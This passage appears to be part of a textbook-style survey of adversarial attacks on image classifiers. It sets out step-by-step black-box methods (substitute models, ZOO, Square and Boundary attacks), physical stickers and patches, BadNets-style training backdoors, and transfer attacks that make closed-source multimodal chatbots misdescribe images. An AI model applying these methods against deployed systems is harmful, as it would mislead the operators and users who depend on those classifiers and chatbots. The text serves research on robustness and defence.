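Many of these rates are low. Changes made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network on only 6.6% of digits and the autoencoder on 2%. Some of the higher rates mean little, because the softmax classifier with the strongest penalty misread 21.2% of unaltered digits. The changes that transferred best to the networks with hidden layers were also the largest, but size alone doesn't explain their success. Changes of 0.14 per pixel fooled the 100-unit network on 48.1% of digits, while Gaussian noise of 0.3 fooled it on 5%.

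All six classifiers were trained on the same digits, so the shared errors might have come from quirks of that training set. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into halves. They trained two networks of different designs on one half and a third network, with the same design as one of the first two, on the other half. This time they altered test digits, first by the smallest change that worked and then by the same change enlarged to 0.1 per pixel.

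| Network attacked and network tested | Error, smallest change (about 0.06) | Error, enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same half, different designs | 6.25% and 26.2% | 96% and 98% |
| Different halves, same design | 5.9% and 8.2% | 27% and 43% |
| Different halves, different designs | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The networks misclassified 2.0–2.1% of unmodified test digits, so the smallest changes had only a slight effect across the two halves. A minimal change moves a digit just past the decision boundary of the network it was made for, and another network's boundary is likely to lie a little further away. Enlarging the change moves many digits past both boundaries, so low transfer rates for minimal changes are poor evidence that a network is safe from transferred attacks.

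An attack built on one network can work on another even if the two don't agree closely. In the earlier example of a linear score with 784 weights of size 0.05, an attacker at ε = 0.1 could take the signs from a different classifier. If the signs of the two sets of weights match at 60% of the pixels, those pixels lower the target's score and the other 40% raise it. The net shift is 0.78, which is 20% of the 3.92 the attacker could achieve with the right weights, but more than five times the typical shift of 0.14 from random signs. One proposed explanation for why separately trained networks would agree even this much is that they learn the same non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

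### Training a substitute

Transfer works better if the attacker's network imitates the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to train such a substitute without a large data set, using only the labels that the target returns:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target and record its labels.
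3. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
4. For each image, compute how the substitute's output for the recorded label changes with each pixel. Add a copy in which every pixel moves by 0.1 according to the sign of this derivative.
5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set.

The fourth step adds images where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help locate the target's decision boundary. Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. When the researchers submitted Gaussian noise instead, the substitutes trained on it failed to learn. Once the substitute is ready, the attacker can run FGSM on it for any number of digits without querying the target again.

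To test the method on a system they did not control, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier automatically and kept its design and weights hidden. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. They trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test digits and another starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The substitutes were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, but FGSM examples made on them at ε = 0.3 fooled MetaMind's classifier 84.24% and 78.72% of the time. The second result matters more for security because that attacker needed no MNIST images to build the substitute.

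Digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google were even easier to fool. With 800 queries and logistic regression as the substitute, the error rates at ε = 0.3 were 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google. The number of queries also doesn't have to double each round. If the attacker expands only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

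These success rates depend heavily on the target and on the size of the allowed pixel changes (ε). Against a network that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, a substitute of the same design achieved 85.22% at ε = 0.5 but only 22.35% at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.4, rates across nine substitute architectures ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the substitute that exactly copied the target's design had the highest. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect.

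*ZOO* (2017) reports much weaker results against the convolutional network design that Carlini and Wagner used. FGSM on a substitute of the same design fooled the target on 40.6% of digits at ε = 0.4, and produced a chosen wrong digit in only 7.48% of attempts. The hosted classifiers were probably easier to fool partly because they were less accurate. Amazon's was a logistic regression, the same type of model as the substitute used to attack it.

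### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can do without a substitute and measure the target's gradient directly. *ZOO* describes an attack of this kind, whose name stands for zeroth-order optimization, meaning optimization that uses a function's values but not its derivatives. To estimate the derivative for one pixel, the attacker submits the image twice, once with a little more ink in that pixel and once with a little less:

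gᵢ ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is the attack's loss, eᵢ is an image with a 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else, and h is a small number, 0.0001 in the experiments. This estimate is called a finite difference. A full gradient for a digit takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 queries, so a 40-step PGD attack would take 62,720. For a colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels, one gradient takes 536,406.

The ZOO attack minimises almost the same function as Carlini and Wagner's, which is based on the gap between two logits. The attacker can't see the logits but can recover the gap from the probabilities. Softmax divides every exp(zᵢ) by the same sum, which cancels when one probability is divided by another, so

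ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

In the earlier example of a 7 with logits of 9 for "7" and 4 for "2", the probabilities were 99.0% and 0.7%. The difference between their logarithms is 5, the same as the difference between the logits. An attacker can therefore recover the differences between logits from precise probabilities, even if the service hides the logits themselves.

ZOO estimates derivatives for 128 randomly chosen pixels at a time, using 256 queries per iteration, and updates those pixels immediately instead of waiting for the full gradient. With a limit of 3,000 iterations on MNIST, one search can use up to 768,000 queries, and the attack repeats the search for up to nine values of the constant c. It fooled the target on all 200 test digits with an average L2 change of 1.50, compared with 1.48 for the Carlini and Wagner attack with the weights. For chosen wrong digits, it succeeded in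 98.9% of attempts, again with changes about as large as those made with the weights. The tanh substitution that Carlini and Wagner used to keep pixels valid flattened the function so much near 0 and 1 that the estimated derivatives vanished, so on MNIST the researchers clipped the pixels instead.

Later methods need fewer queries because they don't measure each pixel separately. Bhagoji, He and colleagues made the number of queries independent of the number of pixels in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) also reports an attack that needs far fewer queries than ZOO.

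Researchers still use MNIST to compare such methods. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) tests ZoAR, a method that reduces the random error in gradient estimates, by attacking an MNIST network. ZoAR needed 5.92 times fewer iterations than a plain zeroth-order method with the same update rule. The gain was smaller with an update rule that already reduces this error.

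### Replacing gradients with random search

An L∞ attack such as FGSM uses only the signs of the derivatives, so it doesn't need their exact values. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) introduced SignHunter, which searches for good signs directly. It starts by moving every pixel by +ε or −ε, then flips all the signs and keeps the flip unless the loss falls. It does the same with each half of the image, each quarter, and so on down to single pixels. For a digit, the full procedure takes about 2,050 queries and should do at least as well as FGSM if finite differences approximate the derivatives well.

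In practice, SignHunter stops much earlier. Against Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network at ε = 0.3, it fooled the network on all 1,000 test digits with an average of 12 queries each. The large budget partly explains this. SignHunter was less efficient under an L2 budget of 3, which allows it to change each pixel by only about 0.1.

SignHunter can succeed in so few trials, where random noise fails, because it changes large blocks of pixels together and keeps the changes that help. The earlier linear score, with weights of size 0.05, shows the effect of using blocks. If the weights have the same sign within each 4 × 4 block, then choosing one random sign per block makes the contributions within a block add up instead of cancelling. The typical shift at ε = 0.1 is then 0.56, four times as large as with one random sign per pixel.

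Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use the same effect in the attack that later became part of AutoAttack. On a greyscale image it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which adds or subtracts ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the change in all its pixels to +ε or all to −ε.
3. Clip the image to the valid range and submit it.
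4. Keep the square if it reduces the gap between the true class's score and the largest other score. Otherwise, restore the previous image.
5. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop when the prediction is wrong.

Each trial uses one query, regardless of the number of pixels. In the standard setting, the first square covers 5% of a photograph. The same share of a digit image would be 6 × 6 pixels.

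Squares work well against convolutional networks because each filter covers only a small patch, and its output can change most when the whole patch changes. A 3 × 3 filter fits inside a 6 × 6 square in 16 positions, but inside a 4 × 9 rectangle of the same area in only 14, and it doesn't fit inside a 2 × 18 strip at all. In tests on ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet photographs, the attack at ε = 0.05 needed an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. When it changed the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square, the average rose to 339. On another network, VGG-16, the median was 1, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the photographs where the attack succeeded.

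### Walking along the boundary

If the target returns only a label, most small changes produce no visible response. The prediction stays at "7" until the image crosses the decision boundary, so neither finite differences nor the Square Attack can tell whether a change helped. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this problem by starting on the wrong side of the boundary. Their Boundary Attack begins with an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original:

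1. Draw images with random pixel values until the network gives one a label other than the true digit. For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class.
2. Take a small step in a random direction, adjusted so that the distance to the original stays the same.
3. Submit the result. If the network now gives the correct label, go back and try another direction.
4. Otherwise, take a small step straight towards the original and submit the image again. Keep the step if the label is still wrong.
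5. Repeat until only negligible steps towards the original succeed.

The attack sets its own step sizes. Close to a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the boundary bends too much over that distance, and the attack shortens its sideways steps. It adjusts the inward steps the same way, based on how often they succeed.

A random image lies at an L2 distance of about 16 from a typical digit, because most of the digit's pixels are close to 0 or 1. If every accepted inward step shortened the distance by 1%, about 225 steps would bring it down to 1.7. The real search takes much longer because the inward steps have to shrink as the image approaches the original.

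Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on the same MNIST network as Carlini and Wagner. They report squared changes averaged over the pixels, which convert to these median L2 lengths:

| Attack | Information used | Median L2, any wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Weights | 5.7 |
| DeepFool | Weights | 1.8 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 1.7 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Weights | 1.3 |

The Boundary Attack's changes were about 28% longer than those of the Carlini and Wagner attack, but slightly shorter than DeepFool's. When the attack had to make the classifier output a chosen wrong digit, the Boundary Attack's changes were 16% longer than Carlini and Wagner's.

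Attacking a classifier without its weights can take many more queries. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack submitted an average of 1.2 million images for each photograph it attacked. With the weights, the Carlini and Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward. Most of the 1.2 million queries serve to shrink a change that is already hard to see, so an attacker who doesn't need the smallest change can stop much earlier.

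Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial classifiers from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the name each classifier returned. These were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

### How much protection does secrecy give?

These results are hard to compare because the researchers attacked different networks. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran every kind of attack on one ordinary convolutional network with 99.1% clean accuracy. The table gives the median L2 change that fooled the network and its accuracy when the L2 change was limited to 1.5. If an attack failed on a digit, the change needed was counted as infinite.

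| Attack | Information from the target | Median L2 | Accuracy at L2 ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient | Weights | 1.1 | 13% |
| Iterative gradient, estimated by finite differences | Output scores | 1.1 | 37% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 1.2 | 21% |
| Transfer from a substitute | Labels, to scale the change | 1.1 | 14% |
| Gaussian noise | Labels, to scale the noise | 5.2 | 96% |

Hiding the weights protected this network very little. The median change needed to fool it grew by at most 0.1, and even the Boundary Attack left only 21% of digits correctly classified with changes of length 1.5. Under the L∞ norm, the transfer attack and the iterative gradient attack had the same results, with a median change of 0.08 and no digits correctly classified at 0.3.

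The transfer result isn't directly comparable with Szegedy and colleagues' low rates, though it looks much better, because the two experiments measure different things. Schott and colleagues ran several gradient attacks on the substitute, then searched along each resulting direction for the smallest multiple that fooled the target. This search needs the target's labels. An attacker with no access to the target would have to guess how far to go, and would either fail on some digits or change others more than necessary. The figure of 1.1 therefore shows that the substitute's directions were good, but not that an attacker could find the right length without access to the target.

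The attack with estimated gradients has the same median as the white-box version but leaves almost three times as many digits correctly classified, possibly because some predictions are so confident that tiny changes to a pixel don't measurably change the loss. The ZOO attack, which uses the gap between log-probabilities, succeeded on every digit in its untargeted test on another network.

An attacker who sees only the network's predicted labels can also fool it by changing a few pixels. Schott and colleagues' Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the network makes a mistake, then restores the original pixels one at a time as long as the mistake remains. It fooled the plain network with a median of 9 changed pixels, compared with 44 without the restoring step. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which uses the weights, had needed about nine on a different network when the target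 was the easiest wrong digit to reach.

A service could try to protect itself by limiting each user's queries. This would hinder the Boundary Attack, which needs many queries, but it would do little against an attacker who can fool a digit classifier in about 12 queries at ε = 0.3. It also wouldn't reliably stop an attack that uses a substitute model, because the attacker needs no more queries once the substitute is trained. Papernot and colleagues point out that several users could also split the queries among themselves, which would make the attack hard to detect.

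## Which attacks go beyond faint pixel noise?

Nearly all the attacks described so far add a change δ to an image and keep δ small under some norm. Few real attackers have to stay within such a limit. They might tilt the page, put a sticker on it, submit an image that contains no digit, or tamper with the training data before the network is trained. Each of these attacks involves a different optimisation problem, and a network that withstands a small δ may have no protection against it.

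### Rotating and shifting the digit

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked an MNIST network by rotating each digit through an angle φ and then shifting it by u pixels sideways and v pixels vertically:

maximise L(T(x; φ, u, v), y) subject to |φ| ≤ 30°, |u| ≤ 3 and |v| ≤ 3

Here T(x; φ, u, v) is the rotated and shifted image. Even a one-pixel shift can exceed an L∞ budget of 0.3, although people can still read the digit. The attacker chooses three numbers instead of 784, so it is practical to try every combination of 31 angles and 5 × 5 shifts, or 775 versions of each digit. The table gives the accuracy of three networks.

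| Attack | Standard network | Trained on L∞ attacks | Trained on random rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 98.65% | 99.53% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 88.02% | 99.35% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73.32% | 51.18% | 98.33% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.84% | 81.23% | 98.78% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.80% | 34.13% | 98.66% |
| Grid, rotations only | 70.98% | 72.03% | 98.23% |
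| Full grid | 26.02% | 1.20% | 95.79% |

Random changes work much better here than random pixel noise does. If every digit had the same 5.8% chance of failing on each random try, ten tries would leave about 55% of digits correct and 775 tries would leave almost none. The measured figures are higher, at 73% and 26%, because some digits fail at many settings while about a quarter stay correct across the whole grid.

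Gradients are a poor guide when searching for the worst rotation and shift. Two hundred gradient steps did less damage to the standard network than ten random guesses. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found large flat regions for MNIST, where a gradient method has no slope to follow. For photographs, they found many low local maxima. In pixel space, PGD had reached maxima of similar height from every starting point.

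Training against L∞ attacks made this network easier to fool with shifts, and its accuracy under the full grid was only 1.20%. Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits mostly solved the problem, so the standard network's failures on MNIST seem to come largely from a lack of such examples. On ImageNet photographs, the same kind of training raised accuracy under the full grid only from 31.42% to 32.90%.

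### One change for many images

FGSM and PGD compute a new δ for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change v that works on most images:

find v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for at least a chosen share of images x

The change v still has to fit within a norm budget, but the attacker computes it once and then adds it to every new image. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. For each image x, if x + v keeps its original label, DeepFool finds a short extra change that carries it across the decision boundary. The algorithm adds this to v, shrinks v if it exceeds the budget, and moves on to the next image. It repeats the pass until v changes the labels of enough images.

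The researchers computed such changes from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, altering each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255 (an L∞ limit of about 0.04). On 50,000 other photographs, the changes altered between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks they attacked. A change made for one network, VGG-19, also altered more than half of the labels given by each of the other five. Training one network further on images with universal changes added helped only partly, as a newly computed change still altered 76.2% of the network's labels, down from 93.7%.

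These changes pushed most photographs towards a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that those labels occupy large regions of the image space. With only ten classes, the maximum share of labels this approach could change would be lower. A pattern that pushed every digit towards "8" could change at most about 90% of the labels, because the 8s would still be labelled "8".

### Visible patches

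An attacker who doesn't need to hide can replace a small part of the image completely. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained a patch p to produce a chosen label wherever it appears:

maximise the average of ln P(target | A(p, x, l, t)) over images x, places l and transformations t

The function A rotates and rescales the patch according to t and pastes it into image x at location l. Pixels inside the patch can take any value and those outside stay the same, so the attack is limited by the patch's area instead of by how much each pixel changes. Because the average covers many backgrounds, the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture.

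The researchers printed a patch designed to produce the label "toaster" and put it on a table next to a banana. The VGG16 network labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added, and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterward. In digital tests, patches also worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. The printed patch was less effective on a phone app that the researchers had not used in training, and it had to fill a large part of the picture to work there.

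Brown and colleagues think the attack works because a photograph may contain several objects but the network has to give one label, so the patch only needs to be more prominent than everything else. People will notice the patch, but they may take it for art, and many systems run without anyone checking each image.

### Printed pictures and solid objects

When a classifier receives its images from a camera, the attacker no longer controls the exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped out the pictures. The table gives their results for changes of up to 16 grey levels out of 255. Each row uses a different random sample of 102 photographs. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that failed after the images were printed and photographed.

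| Attack | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on photographed prints | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative method, aimed at the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on the digital image files worked worst once the images were printed and photographed. The researchers attribute this to the subtler patterns that iterative attacks rely on, which printing and photography destroy more easily. In separate tests, changing brightness or contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of those made with iterative methods.

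An attacker can prepare for such distortions by including them in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this approach expectation over transformation:

maximise the average over t of ln P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))

Here x′ is the altered image or surface pattern, and t is a random distortion such as a new viewpoint, different lighting or camera noise. The function d measures the visible difference after the distortion, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The objective penalises the average difference between the distorted images that reach the classifier, instead of setting a fixed norm budget for the file. Covering a wider range of distortions generally requires a larger change.

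Athalye and colleagues used this method to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle so that an ImageNet classifier would label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and labelled it correctly twice. It had labelled an unaltered print correctly every time. The attack was less successful with a baseball designed to be labelled "espresso", with 59 photographs given that label and 10 labelled correctly.

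*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes a similar attack on road signs. The attack's objective multiplies δ by a mask that is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, and adds a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The researchers averaged the loss over real photographs of signs and simulated distortions. Black and white stickers made their classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 stationary test photographs, and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves rather than taking it from a production car.

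The faint changes that Kurakin and colleagues tried can also be made to survive printing more reliably. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated their experiment with changes of 2 to 16 grey levels. Printing destroyed the ordinary FGSM and PGD changes, but versions of these attacks that computed the loss from the network's predictions on the printed images reduced accuracy to zero in many cases.

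### Images that contain no digit

An adversarial example has a true label that the classifier gets wrong. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped that requirement and searched for any image that a network would confidently call a particular digit k:

maximise P(k | x) subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1

This attack has no original image, so there is no δ to limit. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the highest-scoring one for each digit. Within 50 generations, it found images that looked like television static but that a version of LeNet with a 0.94% test error classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A second version of the algorithm produced more regular patterns. Those the network classified as "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and those it classified as "2" often had a horizontal bar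 in the lower half.

Carlini and Wagner got similar results by starting their attacks from an all-black image and an all-white one. They reached every digit class without producing a recognisable digit. Before any changes, the network already labelled the all-black image, which contains no ink, as "1" and the all-white image as "8".

A standard digit classifier cannot answer "none of these", since softmax always splits a total probability of 1 among the ten digits. Nguyen and colleagues add that the region a network assigns to a digit can be far larger than the part its training images occupy, and that confidence can be very high deep inside that region. They tried adding an eleventh class for fooling images and retraining. After 15 rounds, a quarter of the training images belonged to this class, but they could still evolve new patterns that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.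 Retraining worked better on ImageNet, where one round reduced median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

### Attacks on training

All of these attacks leave the network's weights alone, whereas poisoning attacks tamper with training. If the tampering only makes the network less accurate, ordinary testing is likely to reveal it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the network makes mistakes only when the image contains a trigger the attacker chose.

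Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in an MNIST network. Their attacker is a company that trains the network for a customer. It copies some of the training digits, adds a trigger to each copy, gives the copies false labels and trains on everything together. In effect, it chooses the weights θ to

minimise the sum of L(θ, x, y) over the clean digits plus the sum of L(θ, x + trigger, false label) over the copies

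FGSM holds θ fixed and searches for δ. Here the attacker fixes the change first and then finds weights that respond to it.

One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always blank in MNIST. The false label was the next digit up, so a 3 with the trigger was meant to be classified as a 4. The network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, slightly fewer than the 0.50% for a normally trained network. It gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger. A customer who tested it only on clean digits would find nothing wrong. The same pixel works on almost every digit, whereas an L0 attacker targeting an ordinary network has to choose pixels separately for each one.

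Backdoors also work on photographs of real objects. Gu and colleagues trained a road-sign detector to treat a yellow square as a trigger, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the detector's last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The trigger lowered the retrained detector's accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to only 70.2% for a detector trained without the backdoor.

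### Tests on commercial systems

Researchers have since tried some of these attacks on commercial products. Their experiments measure what an attack can do under test conditions, but not whether or how often criminals use it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models sold in the United States. They designed the stickers on publicly available networks because the cars' software is secret. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Errors in reproducing the attacks probably don't explain the gap, because the reproduced attacks performed about as well as the originals on the research networks, or better. Some of the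 attacks that did work succeeded every time against a particular car's sign recognition.

One likely reason for the low rate is that the cars remember a detected sign until they pass it. A sticker meant to hide a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If it had a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it would hide the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. A fake sign has an easier task, because the car only has to detect it once. Wang and colleagues calculated that some published hiding attacks with apparent success rates of about 50% to 90% would succeed 6.6% of the time or less against cars that remember signs, even if the attacker knew the network fully.

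Chatbots that accept uploaded images are easier to attack in one respect. The attacker can submit a file directly, so faint pixel noise doesn't have to survive a printer or a camera. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered one image so that a chatbot would describe a different one. They had no access to the chatbots' weights, so they used several open image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called features:

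minimise the sum over encoders of D(features of x + δ, features of the target image) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

D measures how far apart the two sets of features are. The attack is still norm-bounded, but it targets a description in words instead of one of ten labels. To help the noise transfer, the researchers varied brightness and colour balance during the search. In the examples they show, the altered images still look like the originals, but commercial chatbots asked to describe them gave answers related to the target image. The attack consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models.

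Attack success varies widely between models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a targeted attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both images and their captions, then asked models whether the two matched. The small GPT-5 models resisted these attacks better than the small GPT-4.1 models.

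## Does the weakness come from the data or from the training?

The same small change often fools two networks trained separately on the same digits, so the weakness is probably not an accident of one set of weights. It could come from the data, because images may contain faint patterns that predict the label. An accurate classifier will learn these patterns even though an attacker can easily reverse them. The weakness could also come from the network or its training, if the data allow a robust classifier but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

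### A toy model with 784 weak clues

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues designed a classification problem in which the data alone cause the weakness. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, one strong feature, and many weak features. The strong feature equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. Each weak feature equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

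Suppose there are 784 weak features, as many as a digit image has pixels, and η = 3/√784 = 0.107. The sign of one weak feature matches the label 54.3% of the time. Averaging all 784 leaves the mean at 0.107y but divides the standard deviation of the noise by √784 = 28, to 0.036. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

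An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.214, or 2η, can subtract 0.214y from every weak feature. This shifts their mean to −0.107y, so their average gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time, although each weak feature has moved by only about a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. The same budget can move the strong feature from 1 to 0.786 but can't change its sign, which still matches the label in 95% of examples.

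The toy model uses the same arithmetic as the linear explanation, but it also explains the weights. The weak features predict the label, so the most accurate classifier has to use them, and more training data would not change that. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier's robust accuracy at this budget is at most 19 times its error rate on unmodified examples, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that when η is at least 4/√784 = 0.143, ordinary training makes a linear SVM rely on the weak features, while training on the worst-case loss makes it ignore them.

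### Which features count as non-robust?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that datasets of real photographs resemble the toy model. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average of y · f(x + δ) stays positive when the attacker chooses the worst permitted change δ for each image. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make that average negative.

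In the toy model, the attack changes a weak feature's average from 0.107 to −0.107, so the feature is useful but non-robust. It lowers the strong feature's average from 0.9 to about 0.69, so that feature is robust. An ordinary loss depends only on how useful a feature is, so a faint texture that predicts "cat" counts as much in training as pointed ears that predict it equally well.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that the definition is vacuous because every data set has non-robust features in this sense. The score u + 10v from the tilted-boundary example counts as a useful non-robust feature because it predicts the digit perfectly, but a small change to v, which is unrelated to the digit, can reverse it. Yet everything useful in the score comes from u, which is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures but argue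 that their experiments rule them out, so the case for non-robust features depends mainly on those experiments.

### Ordinary training on rebuilt images

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. They did not use MNIST. One of their experiments removes non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. Train a robust network by adversarial training.
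2. Take a training image x and pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image over 1,000 gradient steps until the robust network's last hidden layer gives nearly the same values for it as for x.
4. Save the result with the label of x.
5. Do this for every training image, then train a new network on the results in the ordinary way.

The random starting point is essential because anything in the new image that the robust network ignores comes from the starting image, which is unrelated to the label. Only the features that the robust network uses should still predict the label. The table gives accuracy on the original test images.

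| Training images | Training method | Clean | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with a standard network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on images rebuilt with the robust network had 48.20% accuracy under attack, even though its training included no adversarial examples. An ordinary network had 4.49% at the same attack budget. Training on images rebuilt with a standard network gave no such protection, so the robustness doesn't come from the rebuilding itself.

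Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that this robustness is partly an illusion. It was limited under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget, and it almost disappeared when they trained networks on the rebuilt images with self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. Ilyas and colleagues had tested their own network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD under the L2 norm, and accuracy levelled off at about 48%. The two groups used different norms, so both results may be correct. Training on the rebuilt images can make a network resist small L2 changes, but that resistance does not extend reliably to other attacks or other kinds of training.

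### Ordinary training on labels that look wrong

The other experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to train an accurate classifier:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image, either at random or by taking the next class in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Use PGD to find a change with an L2 length of at most 0.5 that makes the network output t. Spread evenly over the image, this is about 2 of the 255 levels per colour value.
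4. Save the changed image with the label t.
5. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the ImageNet groups. In the next-class version, every training image that looks like a cat to a person is labeled "deer", so a network that learned the visible shapes would label the test cats "deer" too. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave this shifted label to only 16.2% of test images and the true label to 43.7%. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns for "deer" that also occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

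The result depends on which network the attack targets. When Ilyas and colleagues made the changes against an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the true label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. Small changes rarely alter an adversarially trained network's prediction, so these images contained few useful patterns for the target class, and the new network learned mostly from the visible shapes.

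The experiment also addresses mixtures such as u + 10v. An attack on that score would change v and leave u almost untouched. A new classifier could then learn u with the wrong labels, or learn v, which does not help identify clean digits. Neither would give high accuracy on clean images.

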